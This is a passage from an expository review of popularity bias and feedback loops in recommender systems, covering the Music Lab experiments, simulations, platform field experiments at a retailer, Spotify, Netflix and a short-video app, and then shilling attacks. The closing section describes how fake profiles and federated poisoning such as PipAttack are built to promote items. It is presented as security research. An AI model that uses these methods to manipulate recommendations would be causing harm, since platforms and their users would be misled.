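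These jumps make hits harder to predict. Miotto and colleagues took videos with 100 views after one day, which put them around the top 15%, and estimated their chance of climbing into the top 5%. Models with ordinary random noise greatly underestimated this chance. A model whose noise allows occasional huge jumps matched the data for the first days, but after that the real videos climbed even more often than it predicted. A head start helps on average, but it does not account for many of the big hits. The videos date from 2011 to 2013, and the data do not separate the effects of news, sharing and YouTube's recommendations.

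### Music Lab

Nobody can rerun YouTube to check whether the same videos would become hits again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music market that they could run several times at once. In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, visited a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

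The site assigned a fifth of the visitors at random to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed the most downloaded songs first. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these figures for the eight worlds:

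| | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

The Gini coefficient in the second experiment's independent group was 0.19. Much of that is due to chance, since 1,100 downloads spread at random across 48 equally appealing songs would give a coefficient of about 0.12.

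In Simon's process with 48 identical songs, one starting play each and no new songs, the Gini coefficient settles at 0.49 on average, close to the result for the sorted lists. Music Lab visitors also responded to the songs themselves, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but imitation alone could produce inequality on this scale.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads between worlds. A song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by 3 percentage points, and the measure is the average of these differences over all songs and all pairs of worlds. In both experiments, unpredictability was higher between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. It was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈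 0.06).

Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, so luck decided much of what happened in any one world. Averaged over the eight worlds, success followed quality closely, and the songs' average ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93.

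A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international visitors, produced similar inequality but less unpredictability. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because each visitor listened to twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The favourites also changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, was in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

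The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. Music Lab also had only 48 songs, and each person could take part only once. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the site showed the least popular songs as the most popular, and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Recommenders that learn from their own output

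Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same download counts. A recommender gives each person a different list, but it trains on what people did with earlier lists, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, reduce the loop to two products and an endless line of customers who each buy one. In terms of songs, a customer left alone picks Harbour with probability p and Quarry otherwise. The service recommends whichever song has sold more, and the customer accepts with probability r. Harbour's chance of the next sale is therefore p(1 − r) + r while it leads and p(1 − r) while it trails. If 60% of customers prefer Harbour, the model gives these results:

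| Recommendations accepted | Harbour's share of sales while it leads | Harbour's share of sales while it trails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 54%, so it soon takes the lead |
| 30% | 72% | 42%, so it can trail for good |
| 50% | 80% | 30%, so it can trail for good |

Once customers accept more than about 17% of recommendations, a few lucky early sales can make Quarry the permanent leader. In that case, at 30% acceptance, Quarry leads 58 to 42, whereas it trails 40 to 60 without recommendations. A measure of concentration would show a small improvement because the split is slightly more equal, even though recommendations have put the less popular choice ahead.

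Fleder and Hosanagar also ran simulations with working recommender algorithms and more realistic customers. Some common designs reduced the diversity of overall sales, including some that deliberately gave popular items less weight, even though each customer could end up with more variety. Suppose four listeners each play a different song, one of which is Harbour, and recommendations then lead the other three to split their plays equally between their own song and Harbour. Those three now hear two songs instead of one, while Harbour's share of all plays rises from 25% to 62.5%. Recommendations can also raise the diversity of sales when they replace bestseller lists, which favour popular items even more.

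Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users over 100 rounds. In each round, the service mixed ten new items into everyone's lists. Each user then chose one item they had not chosen before, based on its appeal and its position in the list. They compared popularity lists, matrix factorisation and two other methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes.

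To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users with ten items each and four in common score 4/16, or 0.25. When the service trained its model only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. When it retrained in every round from the eleventh on, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the gap kept growing. This did not make users more satisfied, and those who became most like their paired user generally did worst. Matrix factorisation and a method based on item attributes made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

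Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, started from four real data sets and retrained eight algorithms over about 50 rounds. In each simulated round, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and gave it a high rating. Nearly every algorithm's recommendations became more unequal over time. On data from the review site Epinions, the average popularity of recommended items rose much faster than the roughly one rating per item per round that random recommendations would have added. Some accurate linear models also recommended fewer different items over time.

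By the last round, much of the data came from the recommender. The average Epinions user started with 35 ratings and added 50, so about 59% of the final log was accepted recommendations. On a MovieLens data set, where users started with 96 ratings on average, the share was about 34%.

Two re-ranking methods, xQuAD and one that matches recommendations to each user's past taste for popular items, kept reducing popularity bias throughout the simulation on MovieLens, but only with strong settings. On Epinions, they sometimes had little effect. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, other simulations of the feedback loop also found that popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less so.

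### When badly served listeners leave

In these simulations, no user ever leaves. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, analyse a loop in which users can gradually leave. Their model has two groups of listeners, each of which likes only its own kind of song. The service uses a single scoring rule to predict a visitor's group from their recorded features, and keeps adjusting the rule to reduce its average error. After a correct prediction, that group visits slightly more often, and after a wrong one, slightly less.

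Because the service learns much faster than visiting habits change, the analysis can assume that the service always uses the best rule for its current mix of visitors. This leaves only two equations, one for each group's visiting rate. Shashidhar and colleagues prove that the two groups can never both disappear, because the best rule cannot be worse than guessing for both at once. Both groups stay if their features point in sufficiently different directions. If the features overlap and the larger group's share of users exceeds a threshold, the rule serves that group at the other's expense, and the smaller group can disappear.

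In one simulated case, the threshold was 35% of users in the favoured group. When that group made up half of all users, the other group left, and when it made up a quarter, both stayed. A group can therefore cause the other to leave without being a majority, probably because its features in this example gave the service a clearer signal.

The threshold also moves as visiting rates change. In another run, the threshold started at 53%, just above the favoured group's 50% share, and both groups began to visit more often. When it fell to 49%, the trend reversed and the niche group left. A service that looked only at the early rounds would have seen visits rising in both groups.

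Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche songs stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played hits. This gap fits the theory, but niche listeners may differ from fans of hits in other ways, so the logs do not show that poor recommendations drove them out. When the researchers fitted their model to these logs and ran it for 100,000 steps, the niche group left. In simulation, making the rule equally accurate for both groups reduced the bias.

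### Changing the assumptions

The results of these models depend largely on how willing users are to accept recommendations. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation by Zhang and co-authors in which users' choices became more relevant as they relied more on recommendations, but consumption also became more unequal. In the model by Chaney and colleagues, list position has such a strong influence that users choose the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them about six times as much. Holzleitner and colleagues ignore position, but their users never choose anything outside the list.

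Exploration, or deliberately recommending items that the system does not rank highest, can help a trailing item overtake an early leader. In the two-song model with 30% acceptance, Harbour gets 42% of sales while it trails. If the service recommends the trailing song 30% of the time, Harbour's share rises to 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%, and it eventually overtakes Quarry. Any exploration rate above about 27% is enough. But Harbour then settles at 63% of sales instead of 72%, because the service keeps recommending Quarry to some people who would rather have Harbour.

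Users of Chaney and colleagues' service became too much alike even though it showed them new items in every round. In a preliminary test, weighting techniques like those described earlier made users less alike and more satisfied.

In Simon's process, adding new songs shrinks the leading song's share of plays but makes the catalogue as a whole more unequal. With 48 identical songs and no new ones, the leader's average share stays at about 9%. If 14% of plays go to new songs instead, that share halves each time total plays grow about 140-fold. The Gini coefficient, however, rises from 0.49 to about 0.80, because the catalogue fills up with songs that hardly anyone has played.

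Some simulation assumptions limit concentration. Chaney and colleagues' users never choose an item twice, so no item can get more than 100 of the 10,000 choices, or 1%, whereas real listeners replay their favourite music. Simulated users also rarely have a choice of recommender. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a study by Buhayh and co-authors in which users could switch to a recommender for a single niche genre, and both niche listeners and the suppliers of niche items benefited.

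A simulation can show that a feedback loop can concentrate attention under given rules of behaviour, but not whether people follow those rules or how strong the effect is on a real platform. Only an experiment with the platform's users can measure how often they accept recommendations for items they would not otherwise have chosen.

A simulation's published description can be ambiguous. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' simulation from its description and ran each method 400 times. The pattern was similar, with much stronger effects under repeated training. But the description did not make clear, for example, whether a new item stayed in users' lists after the round in which it arrived. Lucherini and colleagues tried many versions and kept the one whose results came closest to the original, so the match is weaker evidence that the finding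 holds under other reasonable choices.

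## Field experiments on working platforms

A platform can find out how real users respond to recommendations by randomly assigning users to different recommenders and comparing what each group plays or buys. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups can be attributed to the recommender.

The size and even the direction of the measured effect of recommendations depend on what the comparison group sees. Platforms have compared recommendations with no recommendations, with lists of popular items and with an older version of the same system.

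### Recommendations compared with none

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) analysed an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer randomly divided 1,138,238 visitors into three groups. About 77% saw no recommendations. The other two groups saw a panel on each product page, usually with six products. One group's panel showed products that buyers of the item had also bought, and the other's showed products that viewers of the item had also viewed. Both panels used collaborative filtering, and the site recalculated the similarities between products every three days.

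The simulations by Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted that total sales could become more concentrated even if each customer bought a wider variety. The experiment largely bore this out. Lee and Hosanagar counted purchases by subcategory, such as speakers or desktop computers, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each department of the shop. These are five of the 16 departments:

| Department | No recommendations | Panel based on purchases | Panel based on views |
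|---|---|---|---|
| Home and pets | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Sports and recreation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Toys | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Films, music and books | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The panel based on purchases significantly raised concentration in seven departments, and the panel based on views did so in four. Neither panel significantly lowered it in any department. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory's share of all purchases rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. The increases were larger when Lee and Hosanagar repeated the analysis for single products.

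Individual customers' purchases did not become consistently more or less varied, but customers bought across more parts of the shop. On average, each of the five largest subcategories shared buyers with 36 other subcategories in the group without recommendations and with 52 in the group that saw the purchase panel. Similar customers explored the same parts of the shop, which added to the sales of the top sellers.

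Buyers who saw the purchase panel also bought more items, 2.56 each compared with 2.44 in the control group, and the other panel raised the number of items viewed by 11%. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that niche items sold more than before but lost market share because sales of popular items grew more.

The rise in niche sales is less certain than the rise in concentration. If total purchases per buyer grow by 5%, niche sales grow only if their share shrinks by less than about a twentieth. In Lee and Hosanagar's market share figures, the less popular half of subcategories made up 3.9% of purchases without recommendations and 3.2% with the purchase panel, so niche purchases per buyer fell from 0.095 to 0.082. The difference between the two shares could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the change in the cumulative sales curves on which they base their conclusion.

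### Personalised lists compared with popular ones

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report a Spotify experiment with the opposite result. It covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, all of them saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the ten using each person's music listening and demographic data. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

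| | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | – | 28.9% higher |
| Users who streamed any podcast | – | 36.3% higher |
| Gini coefficient, 1,000 most streamed podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Variety of categories per listener (entropy) | – | 11.5% lower |
| Difference between listeners' mixes of categories | 0.710 | 0.753 |

The entropy measure is 0 for someone who plays podcasts from only one category, and 0.69 for someone who divides their streams equally between two. Personalisation narrowed what each listener heard, but different listeners heard different things, so streams overall spread over more podcasts. At the retailer, individual variety stayed about the same while total sales became more concentrated.

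All of the increase in listening came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. Holtz and colleagues estimate that those who would have tried one anyway streamed slightly fewer. The personalised group also streamed 10% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as the search page. These effects shrank quickly when the experiment ended and Spotify temporarily withdrew the row. Spotify brought back the personalised version for all users in late May, so comparisons after that date are of little use for judging how long the effects would have lasted.

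The two results can both be right, because the control groups saw different things. Suppose 1,000 listeners each play one song. Harbour gets 400 plays if the service recommends nothing, 500 if it gives everyone a personal recommendation, and 700 if it shows everyone a list of hits. Personalisation then raises Harbour's share from 40% to 50% compared with no recommendations, but lowers it from 70% to 50% compared with the list of hits.

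Neither experiment included all three groups, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The retailer and Spotify experiments also differed in algorithms, products and customers. Lee and Hosanagar considered comparing against a popularity list but rejected it, because bestsellers from the whole shop would be irrelevant on a particular product's page and they knew of no retailer that showed them there. A list of popular items is a realistic alternative on a home screen, where the user has not yet chosen anything.

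*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) reports a similar comparison at the online retailer Wayfair. Customers who saw personalised product rankings searched and bought more than customers who all saw the same bestseller ranking. The paper also estimates, from a model of shopping behaviour, that personalisation left customers better off, although the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. The higher sales do not show whether the extra purchases went to bestsellers or to obscure products.

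### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Netflix periodically freezes its recommender for a small share of subscribers and keeps updating it for everyone else. The difference between the two groups measures the combined effect of the updates. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed one such test in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. It covered 8,559,252 subscribers and ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which totalled 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

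In these routine updates, engineers changed the design and training of the model that ranks titles, adjusted how much weight training gives to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, introduced separate rankers for some parts of the app, and revised the input data. None targeted titles by popularity, so the effect on concentration was a by-product.

Aridor and colleagues grouped titles by their number of plays during the test into superstars (the top 5%), the middle (the next 45%) and the long tail (the bottom 50%). Compared with the frozen system, the updated one moved recommendations from the superstars to the middle, and plays shifted the same way. The long tail's share hardly changed. Among the superstars, the shift was strongest for the most popular 1% of titles.

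To measure concentration title by title, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. If three titles have 50%, 30% and 20% of plays, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the shares change to 45%, 32% and 23%, it falls by about 6%, to 0.358. Squaring makes the index depend mostly on the largest titles, so it can fall without any gain for the least popular ones.

| | Updated system compared with frozen system |
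|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Plays changed much less than recommendations did. Viewers can search for a superstar that has dropped down their home page, and they often continue a series they have already started.

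The rise in viewing is evidence that the middling titles suited the people who got them. Spreading recommendations more evenly by offering people things they do not want would probably have reduced viewing. Subscribers with the updated system also watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter. These titles made up a slightly smaller share of all the titles they started, and the share of positive ratings also fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were titles that people would otherwise not have tried. In both groups, the more titles someone had already played, the less well the next one tended to suit them.

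### Why better inference helps the middle first

Aridor and colleagues explain the pattern with a model with one superstar title, one middling title and one rare title. A title's value to a viewer is its general appeal plus a personal part, which is positive for people with a particular taste for it. The recommender has the exact value of the general appeal but only a noisy signal of the personal part, and the signal is noisier for titles with fewer plays.

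The best estimate gives a noisy signal less weight. If personal tastes have a variance of 1, the estimate is

general appeal + w × signal, where w = a/(1 + a).

Here a is the precision of the signal, which equals the system's quality times the amount of data on the title. With almost no data, w is close to 0 and the estimate mostly reflects the title's general appeal, so the superstar gets the highest estimate. With plenty of data, w approaches 1.

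In this example, one viewer's favourite is the middling title and another's is the rare one. Each viewer values their favourite at 1.4 and the superstar at 1.0. For simplicity, every signal happens to be exactly right, and the updates double the system's quality.

| | Middling title | Rare title |
|---|---|---|
| General appeal | 0.4 | 0 |
| Personal part for its fan | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Precision before the updates | 1 | 0.1 |
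| Weight and estimate before | 0.50, giving 0.90 | 0.09, giving 0.13 |
| Precision after the updates | 2 | 0.2 |
| Weight and estimate after | 0.67, giving 1.07 | 0.17, giving 0.23 |

Before the updates, the system recommends the superstar to both viewers, because its value of 1.0 is higher than both estimates. Afterwards, the fan of the middling title is correctly recommended that title. The fan of the rare title still gets the superstar, and would until the system was 25 times as good as at the start. Rare titles also have fewer fans, so each improvement in matching them to viewers adds less to total viewing.

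The users who gain most from better recommendation technology therefore change as a system matures. Fans of the most popular titles benefit first, followed by fans of moderately popular ones. Fans of niche titles gain most only when the system is very good and fans of moderately popular titles have little left to gain. Aridor and colleagues place Netflix in the second of these three phases.

The experiment fits this account but doesn't test it separately. In the main version of the model, the larger gain for the middle is an assumption, and the three-title calculation above shows only how it can arise. The updates also changed several things at once. For example, giving more weight to some viewer actions could have moved recommendations away from superstars even if the system had become no better at reading weak signals.

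### Netflix with older algorithms

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen if Netflix went back to much older methods, a larger change than two months of updates. They fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million US users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from, and then replaced the recommender inside the model, without testing the change on subscribers.

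In the model, a user chooses one title or nothing each day. The chance of choosing a title depends on the user's taste, which the model infers from past viewing, and on a bonus that the title gets if Netflix recommends it. The estimates, with engagement under the current system set at 100, are:

| Recommender | Engagement | Diversity of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 100 | – |
| Matrix factorisation, as used about ten years earlier | 96 | much lower |
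| Most popular titles | 88 | much lower |
| Random titles | 84 | slightly higher at most |

The current system outperforms random recommendations by 16 points. A popularity list achieves 4 points of that gain, or a quarter, and matrix factorisation achieves three quarters. As on Spotify, personalised recommendations spread consumption more widely than a popularity list does.

Zielnicki and colleagues also compared the chance that a user watches a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation, and split the difference into three parts. About 51% of it arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already likely to watch them. Another 42% comes from targeting, meaning that the people who get the recommendation respond to it more strongly than others would. Only 7% comes from exposure alone, although showing a title to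 an average user triples the chance that they will watch it. Targeting had the largest effect on titles of middling popularity, in line with the later experiment.

These figures depend on the assumption that, once the model accounts for what Netflix knows about a user and a title, the remaining variation in what the system shows is effectively random. If the system used information missing from the model, the model could attribute to a recommendation viewing that the user's own taste had caused. The researchers checked the model against a separate experiment in which Netflix randomly varied how often it showed some kinds of titles. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

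The sizes of the gains in the two studies seem inconsistent. Aridor and colleagues note that their 0.21% rise in days with a play is about 5% of the gain from replacing matrix factorisation. At that pace, Netflix would have made the whole decade's gain in a little over three years. Either the tested updates were unusually good, or a model's estimate is not quite comparable with a measured difference between two groups.

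### The tail of a curated catalogue

All the researchers on the Netflix experiment worked for the company at the time. Netflix benefits from evidence that its recommender improves and does more than promote hits, and outsiders cannot rerun the test. Most platform experiments share these limitations to some extent, because only a platform can assign its users to different recommenders.

The catalogue is a more important limit. Netflix commissions or licenses every title, so even the least popular half of its catalogue, about 3,500 titles in the United States, is made up of films and series the company chose to pay for. Most items on music services and YouTube have next to no audience. An unpopular Netflix title may have more data than almost anything in the bottom half of those catalogues. If rare titles gained little on Netflix because the signal was too weak, there is even less reason to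 expect similar updates to help the rarest songs or videos.

The cut-offs could also affect whether the long tail appears to gain. Suppose the top 20% of titles on Netflix had 80% of the plays. If the long tail were defined as the titles with the last 20% of plays, as in some earlier studies, it would cover the bottom 80% of the catalogue. It would then include two thirds of the titles that Aridor and colleagues place in the middle, and the same data might show a gain for the long tail. The overall pattern does not depend on the exact boundaries, since it also appeared when they divided the catalogue into 20 equal groups and when they ranked titles by the frozen group's plays alone.

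### One boosted video and the weeks after it

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Their experiment shows how a temporary change in exposure affects later recommendations.

During the campaign, from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed amount to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the boosted group had a clip in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the others. The average user gets about 400 recommended videos a day, so the boost directly changed at most one of them.

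The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and then the difference disappeared.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the platform's data. A system that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities shows them few celebrity videos, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The boost showed these users such a video. The system then used their response as training data and changed what it showed them afterwards.

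The share of recommended videos about games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of the feed, a relative increase of 3.9%, and stayed up over the next eight weeks. Anime and sport also gained, while books, farming and cars lost. Luo and colleagues found that the categories that gained most were those that had appeared most often, before the campaign, in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. They would expect this pattern if the system had changed its estimate of the interests of the users whose feeds changed.

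The clips might instead have worked like advertisements and changed what people wanted. Luo and colleagues examined this by looking at the share of recommended videos that users watched. It rose in almost every category, and the rise was no greater in those linked to celebrities. Use of live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change. They conclude that advertising alone cannot explain the results, but do not rule out some advertising effect.

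The time of day may also have changed the feed. The platform takes the hour into account when it scores videos, and the boosted group spent more time on the app at night. If the platform shows more games at night, the share of games would rise even if its estimate of these users' tastes stayed the same. Luo and colleagues estimate that people who saw a clip because of the boost used the app 93% more at night that week, which is a surprisingly large effect for one video of under 30 seconds.

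Luo and colleagues expected the system to learn most about people who had been seeing a moderate number of celebrity videos. Those users had the largest changes in the share of celebrity videos in their feeds, at 1.1% and 1.7% of the previous level, but differences of this size were within the range of chance. The evidence for the main effects on use is much stronger, even though the standard errors are too small because they treat each day of a person's use as a separate observation. Even if all eight days of each person's use were identical, the effect on total use would still be more than four standard errors from zero.

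Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is direct evidence for the feedback loop. A short change in what people saw altered their recommendations for weeks. The experiment does not show whether the system discovered tastes users already had or the campaign created new habits that the system then followed.

### Two groups, one log

In most of these experiments, the two groups share a catalogue and a log of past behaviour, so the system may apply what it learns from users in one group to the other. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, point out that, for this reason, a control group can never be fully isolated, so the measured difference may be biased.

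In the sleep campaign, the leak would make the effect look smaller, because the control group's feeds would shift in the same direction. Luo and colleagues expect the leak to be slight, since only a tenth of users were in the boosted group. At Netflix, only a small group was frozen. Most subscribers already had the updated system, and their viewing helped determine which titles became popular for everyone.

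Sharing a log between groups matters most when measuring concentration, because concentration builds up over time. Music Lab avoided this by keeping separate download counts for each "world". The retailer's two panels ran for two weeks and recalculated similarities every three days, which allowed only four or five rounds of learning. Most of the purchases used in those calculations came from before the experiment or from people without a panel. The simulations of repeated retraining ran for far longer, and all their new data came from the recommender. A platform could get closer to those conditions by training each group's recommender only on that group's behaviour, but each model would then have less data.

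### Guaranteed exposure

The Netflix result suggests that better inference alone does little for items with hardly any data. Guaranteeing every new item some showings would supply that data, but each item may need many.

Suppose a typical new song appeals to 5% of the people who hear it and a good one appeals to 10%. If the service plays each song to 100 people, a typical song gets about 5 likes, give or take 2, and a good one gets about 10, give or take 3, so the service would often confuse them. If it plays each song to 400 people, a typical song gets about 20 likes, give or take 4, and a good one gets about 40, give or take 6, so the service would rarely confuse them. On a platform such as YouTube, with 20 million uploads a day, showing each upload to 400 people would require 8 billion showings a day.

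Who sees a title also matters. In the model by Zielnicki and colleagues, exposure triples an average user's chance of watching a title. If one in 1,000 average users would have watched it without that exposure, 400 guaranteed showings to such users lead to about one play. Showing it to people whose past choices suggest an interest would produce more plays, but the platform needs some information about the title, such as its description, to find them.

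The sleep campaign tested part of this idea by giving extra exposure to videos that the platform would seldom have shown. But Luo and colleagues measured its effect on users and on categories of content. The videos also came from celebrities, half of whom had more than a million followers, so their appeal was far from unknown. To find out what guaranteed exposure does for unknown items, a platform would need to guarantee exposure to a random subset of new items, then follow both those items and the rest after the guarantee ended. Even this comparison could overstate the benefit, because each guaranteed showing displaces another item from a feed, possibly a new item without a guarantee.

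## Attack experiments: fake profiles, popular items and rare items

In the sleep campaign, the platform changed people's feeds by raising the ranking scores of a few videos. Outsiders cannot do that, but anyone who can open accounts can add interactions to the log that a recommender learns from. In a fake-profile attack, also called shilling, an attacker adds false users or interactions to make a system recommend an item more or less often. Lam and Riedl wrote in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) that unscrupulous producers may profit from lying to a system so that it recommends their products more often than their competitors'.

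Researchers usually study these attacks offline. They add fake users to a public data set, train a recommender on the combined data, and measure the target item's reach, meaning the share of real users whose top 10, 20 or 50 recommendations include it.

### What each kind of fake profile exploits

A fake profile contains the target item and some other items. According to *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024), the attacker picks some of the other items because they fit the target and others at random as a disguise. Types of attack differ mainly in how the attacker chooses and rates these other items.

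A random profile gives the target the top rating and rates other items around the average of all ratings on the site. An average profile rates each of those other items around that item's own average. In the earlier example, the average film gets 3.7 stars and *Titanic* gets 4.2, so a random profile would rate *Titanic* near 3.7 and an average profile near 4.2. Because an average profile's ratings are close to the usual rating for each film, a system that looks for people with similar ratings will match it to more real users.

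Bandwagon attacks use fake profiles that imitate fans of hits. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) explains that they use the skew in popularity to link the target item to popular items. Because hits are so widely played, the fake profiles slightly resemble those of almost all users. In the small table with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, all four listeners have played Harbour. For Ana, Lantern led with 3 votes and Quarry had 1. Three fake listeners who have played only Harbour and Quarry each share one song with Ana, so Quarry rises to 4 votes and heads her list. If they had played Orchard instead of Harbour, they would share nothing with Ana and add no votes.

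A segment attack does the same for one chosen group by favouring items the group likes. Kim and Woo (2022), in *Discussion about Attacks and Defenses for Fair and Robust Recommendation System Design*, consider all these hand-made profiles unsuitable for attacking deep-learning recommenders.

Attackers produce learned profiles by optimisation. They train a substitute recommender on whatever data they can get, add false users, measure the target item's reach, and adjust the false users to increase it. Profiles that work against the substitute often work against the real system too, because different recommenders learn similar patterns from the same log. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, found that earlier methods had left out part of the effect that changing the false users has on the trained model, and that including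 it made the attacks stronger.

### A rare item disguised as a hit

The clearest example of popularity bias as a security weakness is an attack on federated recommenders. In these systems, each person's device trains the model on that person's own data and sends the server only the resulting changes to the model, which the server averages. People's histories stay private, so attackers cannot see the data that most methods for learning fake profiles need.

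Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, showed that the shared item vectors are enough. As described earlier, the vectors of popular items tend to point in similar directions. A small neural network could tell from an item's vector whether the item belonged to the most popular 10%, the next 35% or the remaining 55%. The attacker can learn roughly how popular each item is from public charts and sales counts. The devices under the attacker's control then send adjustments that do three things:

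1. They raise the target's score for the attacker's own accounts.
2. They move the target's vector until the network classes it among the most popular items.
3. They stay close to the adjustments that the devices would have sent honestly, which makes them hard to spot.

The attack targeted the least popular film in a MovieLens data set and the least popular product in a set of Amazon phone accessories. When the attacker controlled 10% of the users on MovieLens or 5% on Amazon, the target appeared in every user's top five recommendations after about 40 rounds of training. Recommendations otherwise stayed accurate.

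Popularity bias made the attack faster, but the attack did not depend on it entirely. When the attacker controlled 20% of the users, a version that did not disguise the target as a popular item still reached everyone, but it took 17 rounds on MovieLens and 14 on Amazon, much longer than the full version. A version that kept the disguise but did not raise the target's score directly was far less effective.

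The attack also needs unusual access. On MovieLens, 10% is about 600 users, and each of their devices can alter the model's adjustments directly. If a platform trains on its own servers, attackers can only add interactions. Zhang and colleagues also tested false interactions with the target and popular items, which were generally less effective than attacks on the adjustments.

### Are rare items easy to promote?

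*Properties of shilling*, a university lecture slide about systems that compare users with one another, lists items with fewer recommendations as easier to manipulate. The arithmetic of averages seems to support this. Suppose an attacker adds twenty five-star ratings to two items that both average 3.0 stars:

- The item with ten ratings rises to (30 + 100) / 30 = 4.33.
- The item with 10,000 ratings stays at (30,000 + 100) / 10,020 = 3.00. It would take 20,000 false ratings to bring it to 4.33.

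A site can weaken the effect by adding imaginary ratings at the overall average before it calculates each item's score. With 25 imaginary ratings of 3.0, the rare item reaches only 3.73.

A higher average may not get a rare item recommended, however, because the item has to outrank nearly the whole catalogue on each user's list and starts far behind. Tang and colleagues tested this on check-ins from Gowalla, with about 13,100 users and 14,000 places. They added 131 fake users, 1% of the total, and promoted five places at a time. The table gives the share of real users who had at least one of the five in their top 50 after an attack on a matrix factorisation model.

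| Popularity of the target places | Before | After | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 10.1% | 14.1% | 3.9 points | 1.4 |
| Next 20% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 2.5 points | 1.7 |
| Next 25% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2.2 points | 4 |
| Bottom half | 0.05% | 1.8% | 1.8 points | 37 |

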